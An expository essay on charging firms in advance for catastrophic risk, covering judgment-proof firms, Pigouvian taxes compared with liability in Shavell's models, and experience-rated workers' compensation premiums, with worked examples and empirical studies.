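# Charging for catastrophic risk before harm occurs

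## Why charge for a risk before it does harm

An ex ante charge is a payment that a firm owes for imposing a risk on other people, whether or not any harm follows. Examples include the premium a bank pays into a deposit insurance fund and a tax on a dangerous plant. The ordinary rule of accident law is ex post liability, under which a firm owes damages only after it has hurt someone. Liability is much more common than ex ante charges and works reasonably well for most accidents, but it fails when the worst outcome would cost far more than the firm owns. Most of the case for charging in advance starts from this problem.

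### How liability deters

Liability affects a firm before any accident, through what the firm expects to pay. Shavell (2008) sets out the standard model in the survey *Liability for Accidents*. A firm spends x on care. The probability of an accident over a stated period, usually a year, is p(x), which falls as x rises. If a thousand firms each run a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, they will have about one accident a year between them. An accident does harm h, so expected harm is p(x)h, the probability multiplied by the harm. Society does best when the firm picks the x that minimizes x + p(x)h, which means adding precautions until the next dollar of care removes less than a dollar of expected harm.

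Under strict liability a firm pays for every accident it causes, however careful it was. It therefore bears x, and it bears h with probability p(x), so minimising its own expected cost also minimises society's. Under the negligence rule a firm pays only if its care fell short of a standard that courts set. If courts set the standard correctly, the firm meets it, because doing so ends its liability. Even in theory, though, the negligence rule leads firms to do too much of a dangerous activity. A careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to ask whether the activity is worth the remaining danger.

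Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm once, after it occurs. The government doesn't have to estimate p(x), because the firm does that itself. Any charge levied in advance loses this advantage, so it needs a good reason.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) explains why liability after an accident can give a firm too little reason to take care. A party with $30,000 treats an accident that would make it liable for $100,000 exactly as it treats one that would make it liable for $30,000, because it loses everything either way. So a firm whose assets y are smaller than the harm h chooses its spending on care x to minimise x + p(x)y, where p(x) is the probability of an accident, and it spends too little because it counts only y of the harm. In Shavell's model, a strictly liable firm with few enough assets takes no care at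 all, and above that level its care rises with its assets. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it might owe, so even a company worth billions is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster.

Suppose a firm with $100 million runs a plant that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the firm can lose at most its $100 million, so its expected liability is only $100,000 a year. A precaution costing $1 million a year that halved the chance of the accident would reduce expected harm by $5 million a year, but it would reduce the firm's expected liability by only $50,000. The firm would therefore decline the precaution, even if its managers knew the odds perfectly.

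The same gap distorts the decision to run the plant at all. If the plant earns $3 million a year before accident costs, the firm expects an annual profit of $2.9 million, but the plant's expected net loss to society is $7 million a year once all the expected harm is included.

Larger damages would not help, because the firm already stands to lose everything. A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, as Shavell points out, because a firm that meets the standard escapes liability entirely. But in the example, this raises the precaution's value to the firm only from $50,000 to $100,000, still a tenth of its price. The firm will not buy insurance voluntarily either. An actuarially fair policy (one priced at the expected payout) for the full $10 billion would cost $10 million a year, of which $9.9 million would cover losses the firm would never bear. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral firm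 in this position buys no insurance, and that a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets exceed a critical level.

On the other hand, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews an argument by the economist T. Randolph Beard that limited assets can make care cheaper, because money a firm spends on precautions is money that victims might otherwise have taken after an accident. Beard is right, and the effect might matter for common accidents. Here, though, victims would have received the $1 million only if the accident happened despite the precaution, a 1-in-2,000 chance, so the effect lowers the cost of the precaution by only about $500. The effect shrinks as accidents get rarer, which is where the judgment-proof problem is worst.

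If a yearly charge equal to expected harm replaces the threat of damages, the firm owes $10 million a year without the precaution and $5 million with it. The precaution costs $1 million, so the firm buys it. The $3 million plant closes, as it should, because even with the precaution it would cost the firm $6 million a year. The firm can also pay the charge, since $10 million is a tenth of its assets, while the damages would be a hundred times its assets. Shavell made the same point in 1986 about a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses were about $100,000. Requiring its owner to hold millions in assets would shut out operators who could afford to pay for the risk they were creating. He later wrote that a tax on expected harm does not require injurers to have substantial assets.

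The charge has to fall when the firm takes the precaution. A flat $10 million charge would still close plants that are not worth their danger, but it would leave the firm as unwilling as before to spend the extra million on safety. If the firm also remains liable up to the limit of its assets, the exact charge is $9.9 million, because the firm already faces the other $100,000 in expected liability. The charge can deter no matter who receives it. But one firm's payments would take a thousand years to add up to $10 billion, so the charge compensates victims only if many firms pay into a common pool or if an insurer or a state with much more money covers the rest.

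### Do firms really behave this way?

The clearest evidence comes from industrial pollution. American law makes polluters pay for cleaning up toxic sites, and the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay for an insolvent subsidiary. Some regional courts had already applied a narrow rule, so the decision changed the law in only some parts of the country. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2020) used that difference to compare plants belonging to 6,953 parent corporations. Where the decision gave parents new protection, subsidiaries increased their toxic emissions into the ground by roughly 5 to 9 percent over the next five years. They also cut their use of production-process changes to control pollution by 15 to 17 percent, while output did not measurably change. The increase in emissions was concentrated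 in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model predicts.

These percentages come from gradual contamination, with cleanups that average $43 million, so the direction of the effect carries over to a $10 billion accident but the percentages mostly do not. Cleanup claims can also exceed what very large companies are able to pay. Akey and Appel note that the federal Environmental Protection Agency brought claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Assarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. They report that all three companies filed for bankruptcy and the agency recovered a fraction of its claims.

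Liability does still deter firms that have something to lose. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of state cleanup laws, found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of pollution releases, though small firms, which were partly sheltered from it, may have specialised in riskier processes. Requiring firms to insure against damage they could not otherwise pay for also changes their behaviour. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a Texas rule that required this of oil and gas drillers. Small drillers' environmental records improved substantially and their production fell, with most of the lost production moving to larger firms that had better records. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based the premiums on a driller's safety history and its ability to cover environmental costs.

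### Other ways out of liability

A firm can also avoid paying because nobody brings it to court. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this "disappearing defendant" from the judgment-proof one because the remedies differ. If victims can identify the culprit only a quarter of the time, courts can in principle quadruple the damages when they do, so that the firm's expected liability equals the harm it causes. This works only if the firm can pay four times the harm.

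Liability may fail to deter harm when its cause is hard to prove. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more probably than not caused the loss. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that a polluter has no motive to reduce the risk if it knows that the probability it caused a loss will always be below 50 percent. If ten factories each caused a tenth of the cancers in a valley, none would be liable. Some courts instead charge each defendant in proportion to the likelihood that it was the cause, which restores the incentive if they can estimate that likelihood.

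Firms are harder to hold liable when the harm they cause appears late. Calhoun and Hiller, writing about the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville, describe injuries that emerge only after a latency period, in scattered people, often as diseases that also have other causes. Powerful companies could postpone liability for such injuries and sometimes escape it. By the time the diseases appear, the firm may have dissolved or transferred the risk to someone else. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, analyse how firms avoid damages by moving hazardous tasks to separate companies. Small firms also enter hazardous industries for ordinary market reasons, so their presence in large numbers does not prove evasion.

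Regulators can face the same problem. In *Too Liable To Regulate*, Macey, Baer and Drall (2026) describe fossil-fuel companies whose cleanup obligations are so large that regulators decline to enforce them, apparently because they fear that doing so would push the companies into liquidation and leave taxpayers to pay for cleaning up the abandoned wells and mines.

### What a charge has to know

In the worked example, everybody knew that the chance was 1 in 1,000. In practice, the firm may have a fair idea of its risk while the authority setting the charge has a poor one. Economists call the firm's extra knowledge private information. When accidents are rare, the authority learns about the risk very slowly from experience. A plant with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 has about a 95 percent chance of running for fifty years without an accident, and a plant with half that risk has about a 97.5 percent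 chance, so fifty years without an accident barely distinguishes them.

The charge can work even if the authority's estimate of the risk is well off. The firm in the example buys the $1 million precaution as long as halving its charge saves more than $1 million, so the authority could put the risk at a quarter of its true level and still get the right decision. Liability understated the same risk by a factor of a hundred. But the charge works only if the authority can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. Otherwise taking it doesn't lower the charge, and the firm won't take it.

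Insurance also brings a risk of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Shavell (1986) gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that must by law buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can see how often the utility inspects its equipment and how well it trains its operators, it can charge less for good practice, and the utility takes proper care. If the insurer cannot see these things, the utility may skimp on them, whereas without insurance it would at least have its own $200 million at stake. Compulsory insurance can therefore leave a plant more dangerous than it would be under the flawed liability rule that insurance was meant to fix. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) likewise concludes that insurance requirements tend to improve care when insurers can observe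 it and reduce care when they cannot. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks and broadly favours insurance as a regulator, attaches the same condition, that insurers can observe care.

Governments and courts have tried many instruments, and some of them don't require a probability estimate. The table lists the main ones, with ordinary liability in the top row for comparison.

| Instrument | Who pays | When | Must anyone estimate the probability? |
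|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post liability | The firm that caused the harm | After the harm | No public authority; the firm judges its own risk |
| Tax equal to expected harm | The firm creating the risk | Regularly, while the risk lasts | Yes, the government |
| Experience-rated premium, as in workers' compensation | The employer | Each year | Yes, the insurer, from past claims |
| Risk-based deposit insurance premium | The bank | Regularly, while the bank is open | Yes, the deposit insurer |
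| Fee for a government guarantee, priced as an option | The firm holding the guarantee | While the guarantee runs | Yes, by way of a pricing formula |
| Charge based on market prices, such as the interest on subordinated debt (borrowing repaid only after other creditors) | The bank | While the debt is outstanding | Yes, but investors do it |
| Premium based on an engineering calculation | The plant operator | Regularly, while the plant runs | Yes, engineers, from failure rates of parts and operators |
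| Premium for a risk with no accident record | The firm creating the risk | Regularly, while the cover runs | Yes, by expert judgment or modelling |
| Levy on an industry's products, such as oil and chemicals | Every producer or importer | As goods are produced or sold | No |
| Retrospective assessment | The members of the industry | After one member causes a large loss | No |
| Assurance bond | The firm starting the activity | Before it starts; the firm gets the money back if no harm occurs | No, only the size of the possible loss |
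| Financial responsibility requirement (proof by insurance, bond or assets that a firm can pay a stated sum) | The firm, through the cost of the proof | Before it starts, and while it operates | Only if an insurer or guarantor has to price the cover |
| Lawsuit over exposure | The firm that exposed people to the hazard | After the exposure, before any illness | Often, as evidence that the exposure raised the risk |

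## A tax equal to the expected harm

The simplest ex ante charge is a tax. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist A. C. Pigou, equals the harm an activity does to other people. When the harm depends on chance, the tax equals the expected harm, like the $10 million a year that the plant in the earlier example would owe. Few real taxes are set separately for each plant. Most charge everyone the same rate on something easy to count, such as barrels or tonnes. The main question in the theory is how much less effective these cruder taxes are than taxes set for each plant, and whether liability, despite its faults, would do better.

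### One tax rate for firms with different risks

Shavell's *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2010) models firms that differ in how dangerous they are. Each firm chooses an amount x of some activity, such as shipping oil by tanker, and earns a benefit b(x) from it. (Earlier, x was spending on care.) Each unit of activity causes expected harm y, which depends on things like the strength of the tanker's hull and the fishing grounds near its route. Society does best when each firm expands until one more unit brings it a benefit of y. But the government can't observe y, so it charges every firm the same tax t per unit. Every firm then expands until one more unit brings it a benefit of t, so safe and dangerous firms do the same amount.

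The best single rate is the average of y across all the firms, because a tax that doesn't vary by firm has to treat every unit of activity as average. That rate is too high for safer firms, which do too little as a result, and too low for more dangerous ones, which do too much.

Strict liability doesn't have this problem, since a firm that has to pay for the harm it causes pays according to its own y. But victims don't always sue, because they may be unable to trace the harm or it may be too small to be worth a lawsuit. If they sue with probability p, a firm expects to pay only py per unit, so it does too much of the activity.

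For example, let b(x) = 10x − x²/2, so that one more unit is worth 10 − x to the firm. Half the firms have y = 2 and half have y = 6, so their ideal amounts of activity are 8 and 4. A firm that is d units away from its ideal amount reduces net benefit by d²/2. The best tax is 4, which leads every firm to choose 6. Each firm is then 2 units away from its ideal, so the average loss is 2, out of a possible average net benefit of 20. Under liability, a firm is (1−p)y units above its ideal, and the average loss is 10(1−p)². This is less than 2 when p, the probability that victims sue, exceeds about 0.55, so liability then does better than the tax.

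| Rule | Activity of firms with y = 2 | Activity of firms with y = 6 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| No tax and no liability | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tax of 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Liability, with suit half the time | 9 | 7 | 2.5 |
| The same liability plus a tax of 2 | 7 | 5 | 0.5 |
| The same liability plus a tax of 4 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The threshold depends on how much the firms differ. If the two types had y = 3 and y = 5, the tax would lose only 0.5, and liability would match it only if victims sued about 76 percent of the time. If all the firms were identical, a tax at the right rate would always beat imperfect liability.

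The table also shows why it is best to use both liability and the tax. Shavell proves that the best combination makes firms that lose in court pay for the whole harm, and uses the tax only to make up for the suits that victims never bring. Liability charges more dangerous firms more, while the tax charges every firm the same amount, so it never makes sense to reduce damages and raise the tax to compensate. In the example the best tax is 4(1−p), which is 2 when victims sue half the time. A government that charged the full tax of 4 on top of liability would make firms pay twice for some of the harm, and the result would be worse than the tax alone.

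### A tax that ignores precautions

In Shavell's second version, firms choose how safe to make each unit as well as how much to do. They can, for example, train a tanker's crew or hire a pilot boat. He assumes that the tax doesn't depend on such precautions, because they are costly to verify or because firms choose them after the tax is due.

Suppose each unit of activity causes expected harm of 4, and a firm can cut this to 2 by spending 1 per unit on training. The firm should train, because the total cost per unit would fall from 4 to 3. But under a flat tax of 4, it would pay 5 per unit with training and 4 without, so it doesn't train. It chooses an activity level of 6, which is the right level for an untrained crew, and the net benefit to society is 18 instead of 24.5. About a quarter of the possible benefit is lost even though the tax equals the expected harm the firm causes.

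Liability gives the firm a reason to train its crew, because a trained crew causes fewer accidents that the firm must pay for. In this example the firm trains as long as victims sue more than half the time. If they sue 80 percent of the time, the firm trains and exceeds the ideal activity level of 7 by only 0.4, and adding a tax of 0.4 per unit removes the excess. When firms can choose any level of care, as in Shavell's own version, firms facing liability with p below 1 take some care but less than the ideal amount. The tax can't fix that, because it corrects only the level of activity.

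Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution to the Problem*, uses dogs to illustrate combining a tax with liability. Barking and chewed-up gardens are rarely worth a lawsuit, so a tax on owning a dog would make sense for those harms. The tax wouldn't persuade anybody to keep a dog on a lead, but the threat of liability for a bite might.

### What a wrong estimate costs

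A tax also leads firms to the wrong choice if the government misjudges the risk. Suppose every firm has y = 4, so that the right tax is 4, firms choose 6, and the net benefit is 18. If the government charges 8, double the right rate, firms choose 2 and society loses 8. That is the same loss as with no tax, when firms choose 10. If it charges 2, half the right rate, firms choose 8 and society loses only 2, so the tax still captures three quarters of the possible gain.

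This happens because the loss grows with the square of the gap between the tax and the harm. The harm here is 4, so a tax of 2 is off by 2, while a tax of 8 or no tax is off by 4. The loss follows this rule because, in this example, each extra dollar of tax removes one unit of activity, whatever the tax level. If doubling the tax always halved activity instead, with the same 6 units at a tax of 4, charging half the harm would lose about 7.4 and charging double would lose about 4.6.

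The result also depends on the activity being worth having. With y = 9, the ideal amount of activity is 1 unit, with a net benefit of 0.5. A doubled tax would shut the activity down and lose that 0.5. A halved tax would lose about 10, and no tax would lose 40.5. With this benefit function, banning the activity loses less than leaving it untaxed whenever y is above 5. A government that finds it hard to estimate a catastrophic risk therefore can't assume that charging too little is the safer mistake.

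A regulator that is unsure of the expected harm should charge the average of its estimates, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, for the same reason that a single tax on unequal firms should equal their average harm. This average can be far from its best guess. Suppose engineers think that a plant's yearly chance of a $10 billion accident is probably 1 in 10,000, but see one chance in ten that it is really 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 920, so the tax should be $10.9 million a year, nearly eleven times the $1 million that the most likely figure implies. The plant's owner is likely to object that most of the tax comes from a scenario the engineers think is probably false.

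### The total and the change

A firm decides whether to run a plant based on its total tax bill, and whether to buy a precaution based on how much the precaution would lower that bill. A tax can lead to the right choice in either decision and the wrong choice in the other.

The plant owes $10 million a year, or $5 million if it takes a $1 million precaution. Suppose the government overestimates both figures by $4 million and charges $14 million or $9 million. The precaution still saves the firm $5 million in tax, so it takes the right amount of care if it stays open. But if the plant earns $8 million a year before these costs, the firm will close it, even though with the precaution it would have been worth $2 million a year to society. Suppose instead that the government charges $5 million with or without the precaution. That is the right tax for a plant with the precaution, but it gives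 the firm no reason to take it. The plant stays open and does $10 million of expected harm a year, which is more than the $8 million it earns.

A proportional error in the estimated risk affects both whether the firm takes the precaution and whether it stays open, though not equally. If the government puts the risk at a quarter of its true level, the firm still buys the precaution. But a plant earning $3 million would stay open, because it would pay only $2.25 million for the precaution and the tax, when the true cost is $6 million. If the government puts the risk below a fifth of its true level, the precaution no longer pays for itself, so the firm doesn't buy it.

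Engineers may well know that a second safety valve halves the chance of an explosion without knowing what that chance is. That isn't enough to set a tax discount for installing the valve, because the discount has to be in dollars and its size depends on the original chance. But a regulator could still require the valve and let the tax cover the remaining risk. Shavell suggests a similar arrangement, in which courts would use the negligence rule to control how carefully firms act, and the tax would control how much of the activity they do.

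### Taxing firms with limited assets

Shavell leaves limited assets out of his formal model, but in the longer article he shows that they weaken a tax less than they weaken damages. A firm can't pay more than it owns under either, but it owes the tax every year and damages only in the rare year when there is an accident. So if the possible harm exceeds a firm's assets, the firm always pays more on average under the tax than under liability. This holds even for a firm that can't afford the tax. If the owner of the plant had only $4 million, the $10 million tax would take all of it in the first year, while expected liability would be $4,000 a year. The tax would have to be due in advance, though, or the owner could run the plant for a year and then not pay.

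Limited assets act like a low p in the numerical example. A firm that can pay only a hundredth of the harm expects to pay y/100 per unit, just as if victims sued one time in a hundred. With p = 0.01, liability alone loses 9.8 and the crude average tax still loses 2. The best tax on top of liability is 3.96, almost the whole expected harm. A firm that an accident would bankrupt many times over also saves almost nothing in expected damages by training its crew, so Shavell's main reason for preferring liability in most accidents, that it makes firms careful, has little force here. A tax that ignores precautions doesn't make such a firm careful either, but it does make the firm pay for the risk.

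### Why governments rarely use them

Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, think governments should use these taxes far more. In *Toward a Pigouvian State* (2015), they found only a few examples in American law, and no federal agency that had ever imposed one. Their best example is the tax on ozone-depleting chemicals that Congress passed in 1989, with a rate proportional to each chemical's potential to damage the ozone layer. Congress has also taxed mined coal because of the damage mining does, but they found no sign that it had tried to calculate that damage and set the tax to match.

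Their main argument is that a regulator needs to know less to set a tax than to order factories to install a particular filter. The order requires knowing what both the pollution and the filter cost, while a regulator setting a tax only has to know what the pollution costs and can leave the factory to work out the cost of the filter. A tax also gives the factory a reason to invent something cheaper than the filter. They say such taxes are rare partly for political reasons. Companies that sell filters lobby for rules that require them, and established firms may like rules with high fixed costs that keep out newcomers. Conservatives dislike taxes, and many liberals dislike letting a company pay to pollute.

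Fleischer, in *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes*, objects that a uniform tax is easy to design only if everybody causes the same harm with each additional unit of the activity. Carbon dioxide meets that condition, and he thinks a carbon tax would work well, but he expects many food taxes to do little for public health. Masur and Posner reply that any regulation that depends on calculating harm has the same difficulty. Their reply is fair if the alternative is regulation, but it doesn't answer Shavell, whose alternative is liability, where the government only has to measure harm that has already happened.

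Shavell considers politics at most a secondary explanation, because he thinks liability is better for most accidents. The expected harm from a crane depends on its size, its load, the care of its operator and the number of people walking underneath. A tax inspector would have to check all this for every crane, while a court only looks at the few cranes that drop something. Widely spread air pollution is different because the harm depends mostly on the quantity, and victims can hardly ever prove whose smoke made them ill. A chemical that leaks into the ground is more like the crane, because the harm depends on who lives nearby and whether they drink from wells.

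Large industrial hazards fit neither pattern neatly. Their risk depends on as many details as a crane's, and the chance of collecting full damages is far lower. But there are few of them and each does a lot of expected harm, so inspecting them costs little relative to that harm. If a government spent $200,000 a year assessing the plant in the example, that would be 2 percent of the $10 million tax.

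Masur and Posner argue that many agencies could plausibly impose such a tax without a new law. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, could set a standard that allowed almost no risk, expect firms to break it, and fine each firm an amount equal to the expected harm. The fines they describe were capped at $7,000 per violation, so raising $10 million a year from one plant would take more than 1,400 maximum fines. They suggest the agency could go to court over larger hazards.

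The argument has also become harder to make since February 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that a 1977 law allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not allow him to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax, and that Congress grants the two separately and expressly (Reason 2026). The case concerned only presidential tariffs under one statute, and Congress has expressly authorized the fines in Masur and Posner's scheme. Still, a company facing a fine that worked like a tax could now cite the opinion against it, so anyone who wants a tax on catastrophic risk probably has to persuade Congress.

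A reviewer of Shavell's 2011 article pointed out that a firm with liability insurance pays a premium based on what its insurer expects to pay out, so liability often works like a tax on expected harm even without a tax law. Shavell agreed up to a point, but noted that policies usually leave the firm to bear part of the loss and that an insurer may refuse to renew after an accident. The comparison holds only up to the limit of the firm's coverage, which may be low if the firm is judgment-proof.

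## Workers' compensation premiums that follow a firm's accident record

Nearly every American state requires employers to carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays for medical care and part of lost wages when a worker is injured on the job, whoever was at fault. It has more data behind it than any other ex ante charge, because workers get hurt often enough for a firm's own accidents to show how dangerous the firm is. Insurers use that record to adjust the firm's premium, a practice called experience rating. A dangerous firm can therefore pay more than a safe one in the same business, whereas both would pay the same under Shavell's uniform tax.

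### How the premium works

Premiums start from an average rate for each class of job, charged per $100 of payroll. The National Council on Compensation Insurance collects claims data and does these calculations in most states. Its guide *ABCs of Experience Rating* gives the example of a roofing company with a payroll of $270,000. The rates are $63.17 for roofers and $0.75 for clerks, which comes to $126,865. The insurer then multiplies this by the firm's experience modification factor, or mod. The roofing company's mod is 1.25, meaning its record is worse than average, so it pays $158,581.

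The formula for the mod is:

Mod = (Ap + W·Ae + (1−W)·Ee + B) / (E + B)

- E is the firm's expected losses, meaning what an average firm with the same payroll in the same classes would have cost its insurer over the rating period, usually three years.
- Ap is the firm's actual primary losses. NCCI splits each claim at a fixed point, $18,000 in most states in 2021, and the part below that point is primary.
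- Ae is the firm's actual excess losses, the parts of its claims above the split point. Ee is the excess part of its expected losses.
- W is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the firm's own excess losses get. The remaining weight goes to the expected figure.
- B is the ballast, an amount added to the top and bottom of the fraction to keep the mod close to 1.

NCCI gives the example of a firm with expected losses of $176,190, of which $120,018 is excess. Its actual losses were $68,584 primary and $31,985 excess, the weight on excess losses (W) is 0.14, and the ballast (B) is $47,400. The numerator is 68,584 + 4,478 + 103,215 + 47,400 = $223,677 and the denominator is 176,190 + 47,400 = $223,590, so the experience modification factor, or mod, is 1.00. The firm got no discount even though its actual losses were 43 percent below expected, because its primary losses were higher than expected and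 the savings on its excess losses counted at only 14 percent of their value.

NCCI gives primary losses more weight because the number of accidents predicts future costs better than the cost of any one accident. How badly someone is hurt in a fall is largely chance, but repeated falls at the same firm suggest a hazard such as a bad floor.

The table adds one more accident, or a group of them, to this firm's record. The last column assumes that each accident counts for three years and that the firm's premium before the mod stays at $82,425, the figure NCCI gives for the firm's 2017 policy.

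| Added to the record | Mod | Extra premium over three years |
|---|---|---|
| One claim of $18,000 | 1.08 | about $20,000 |
| One claim of $50,000 | 1.10 | about $25,000 |
| Ten claims of $5,000 | 1.22 | about $55,000 |
| One claim of $250,000 | 1.23 | about $56,000 |
| One claim of $5 million | 1.23 | about $56,000 |

The last two rows match because NCCI ignores the part of any claim above a state limit, which is $250,000 in its illustration. So this firm pays about $1.11 for each dollar of a claim up to $18,000, about 15 cents for each dollar from there to $250,000, and nothing above that.

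### Why small firms' records count for little

Suppose a trade has 3 injuries per 100 workers a year. A firm with ten workers would average 0.9 injuries over three years and have none 41 percent of the time. A firm of the same size that is half as dangerous would have none 64 percent of the time, so a clean record is weak evidence of which kind of firm it is. With 1,000 workers, the first firm would average 90 injuries and the second 45, and either count would rarely differ from its average by more than about 20.

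NCCI gives small employers a low W and a ballast that is large relative to their expected losses, because a small firm might go years without a claim and then have one injury that costs many times its total premiums. Both depend on expected losses rather than headcount. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, which runs its own plan, points out that an employer with many workers in low-hazard jobs still gets little weight for a good record.

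The smallest firms get no individual rating. In NCCI's example, a firm needs about $12,000 of premium over two years to qualify, and below that its mod is 1.00 regardless of how many of its workers are injured. Insurers do little to adjust these firms' prices for their accidents. Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (*Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance*, 2012) found that a $10,000 claim raised the price for a small unrated California firm by about 0.5 percent, compared with 15.6 percent for a rated one.

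### Do the premiums make workplaces safer?

The largest estimate comes from *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1989), which estimated that fatality rates would rise by more than 20 percent without workers' compensation. The study compared American workers' wages, benefits and fatality rates, using a 1982 household survey and federal data on deaths at work. The finding is valuable because employers can't easily hide a death, but it covers class rates as well as experience rating, and it comes from a statistical comparison rather than a change in anyone's premium.

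One way to isolate the effect of experience rating is to compare large firms with small ones, since the premiums of large firms follow their own records more closely. Large firms therefore have more reason to limit claims, so their claims should rise less when states raise benefits. Ruser (1991), in *Workers' Compensation and Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, followed manufacturing establishments from 1979 to 1984 and found that lost-workday cases generally increased when benefits rose, but less in larger establishments. His earlier article, *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, tested the same prediction on 25 manufacturing industries. The smaller increase could come from preventing injuries or from contesting claims, though, and large firms differ from small ones in other ways too.

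Neuhauser and his colleagues made a better comparison, between California firms that had just become large enough for experience rating and similar firms that had not. By the third year, claims or claim costs were 8 to 16 percent lower in the newly rated firms, depending on the statistical method. These results come from conference slides, some of them marked preliminary.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?*, repeated the threshold comparison with 5,309 newly rated employers and 2,644 unrated ones. Claims per dollar of payroll fell 17 percent more in the rated group in the first year. The sample was too small for a firm conclusion, and the estimate is consistent with anything from a 41 percent fall to a 17 percent rise. The study's summary gives the 17 percent figure without this warning.

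Their second test is stronger. It compared 14,757 employers whose mod had risen from below 1.00 to above it, by an average of 34 percentage points, with 226,177 other rated employers. A mod usually rises after an unlucky year, so claims would tend to fall afterward anyway. In this group they fell from about 200 to 121 per $100 million of payroll before the higher mod took effect. Zhang and her colleagues excluded that drop by measuring from the year after it, which doesn't enter the new mod. Claims then fell 3 percent more than in the comparison group in the first year and 8 percent more by the third, and both differences were statistically significant.

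Some of that could still be recovery from a bad period of more than a year. The study was also written by employees of the California rating bureau, which calculates the mods. But the estimate is modest, and it agrees with the wider literature. *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) found moderate evidence, from six studies, that introducing experience rating lowers the frequency of injuries. "Moderate" refers to the number of good studies and how well they agree, not to the size of the effect.

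In the California data, the fall over three years was 8 percent for medium-sized firms, 5 percent for large ones and 2 percent for small ones. Zhang and her colleagues also examined three industries separately. Construction firms had the largest fall, 15 percent by the third year, perhaps because some projects are open only to contractors with a low mod.

### Fewer injuries or fewer reports?

A firm can also lower its mod by not reporting injuries. Suppose a worker at the firm in NCCI's example had a $4,000 medical bill and took no time off. Reporting the claim at full value would add about $4,400 to the firm's premiums over three years, so paying the doctor directly would cost slightly less. To discourage this, most states that use NCCI's plan count only 30 percent of a claim that involves no lost wages, which reduces the added premiums to about $1,300.

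Evidence from Canada suggests that firms manage claims as well as hazards. Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason studied British Columbia, which introduced a modest experience rating program in 1986. The number of claims fell for short-term disability and for injuries needing only health care, which are the easiest claims to discourage. The costs of most types of claim did not change.

Ontario strengthened experience rating for all firms in 2004. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, followed 21,558 Ontario firms from 1998 to 2007 and found lower rates of many kinds of claim after the change. But claims had already been falling, and the uneven pattern across claim types led them to suspect that firms were focusing partly on managing claims and costs. Tompa told Canadian HR Reporter (*Is experience rating hurting prevention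 efforts?*) that experience rating seemed to affect what happens after an injury more than prevention. Some of that is good for workers, such as helping them return to a suitable job, but some isn't. According to the advocacy group Injured Workers Online's *Experience Rating*, a 2013 report for Ontario's compensation board found that claim suppression was real but could not quantify it. The group also says that firms have an incentive to give dangerous work to temporary workers to avoid premium increases.

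Firms can also cheat on the class rate by giving workers safer job titles. At the roofing company's rates, reporting $50,000 of roofers' pay as clerks' pay would save about $31,000 a year before the mod. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) used federal investigations of workplace accidents to find workers who had been doing tasks outside their official duties. When legislation made the insurance more expensive, employers paid workers more for bearing the risk of death in such tasks. Makowsky and Bacon take this as evidence that many firms misclassify workers to evade premiums.

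Researchers have a few ways to tell whether injuries fell or only reports did. Deaths are the most reliable measure, as in Viscusi and Moore's study, but they are too rare to use for most firms. Researchers can also compare minor claims with serious ones, since minor ones are easier to hide. In the California study, by the third year, claims involving lost work time had fallen 11 percent more than in the comparison group, and all claims had fallen 8 percent more. Suppression would usually produce the opposite pattern. A third method is to check the average cost of a claim, which should rise if small claims go unreported. Neuhauser and his colleagues found that the average had not changed and concluded that firms had become safer.

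None of these tests is conclusive. Employers in Washington State can keep an injured worker on salary to protect a discount for having no lost-time claims, so serious injuries can also go uncounted. A firm that hid small claims while fighting hard over large ones might leave the average cost per claim roughly unchanged. Still, serious claims fell the most, which probably would not have happened if most of the effect were suppression. A reasonable reading is that experience rating reduces real injuries by several percent and reported injuries by somewhat more.

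### Why the method cannot price a catastrophe

A clean record is weak evidence of how likely a rare accident is. A plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding each year has a 99.9 percent chance of going ten years without an explosion, and a plant ten times as dangerous has a 99 percent chance. If an insurer thought a plant was equally likely to be either kind, ten years without an explosion would raise its estimate of the chance that the plant was the safer kind from 50 percent to only 50.2 percent. The two plants would pay practically the same premium, even though the more dangerous one should pay ten times as much.

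Pooling the records of many plants helps a little. A thousand plants of the safer kind would average about one explosion in ten years, with a 37 percent chance of none. Even a good estimate of the average would only justify charging every plant the same amount.

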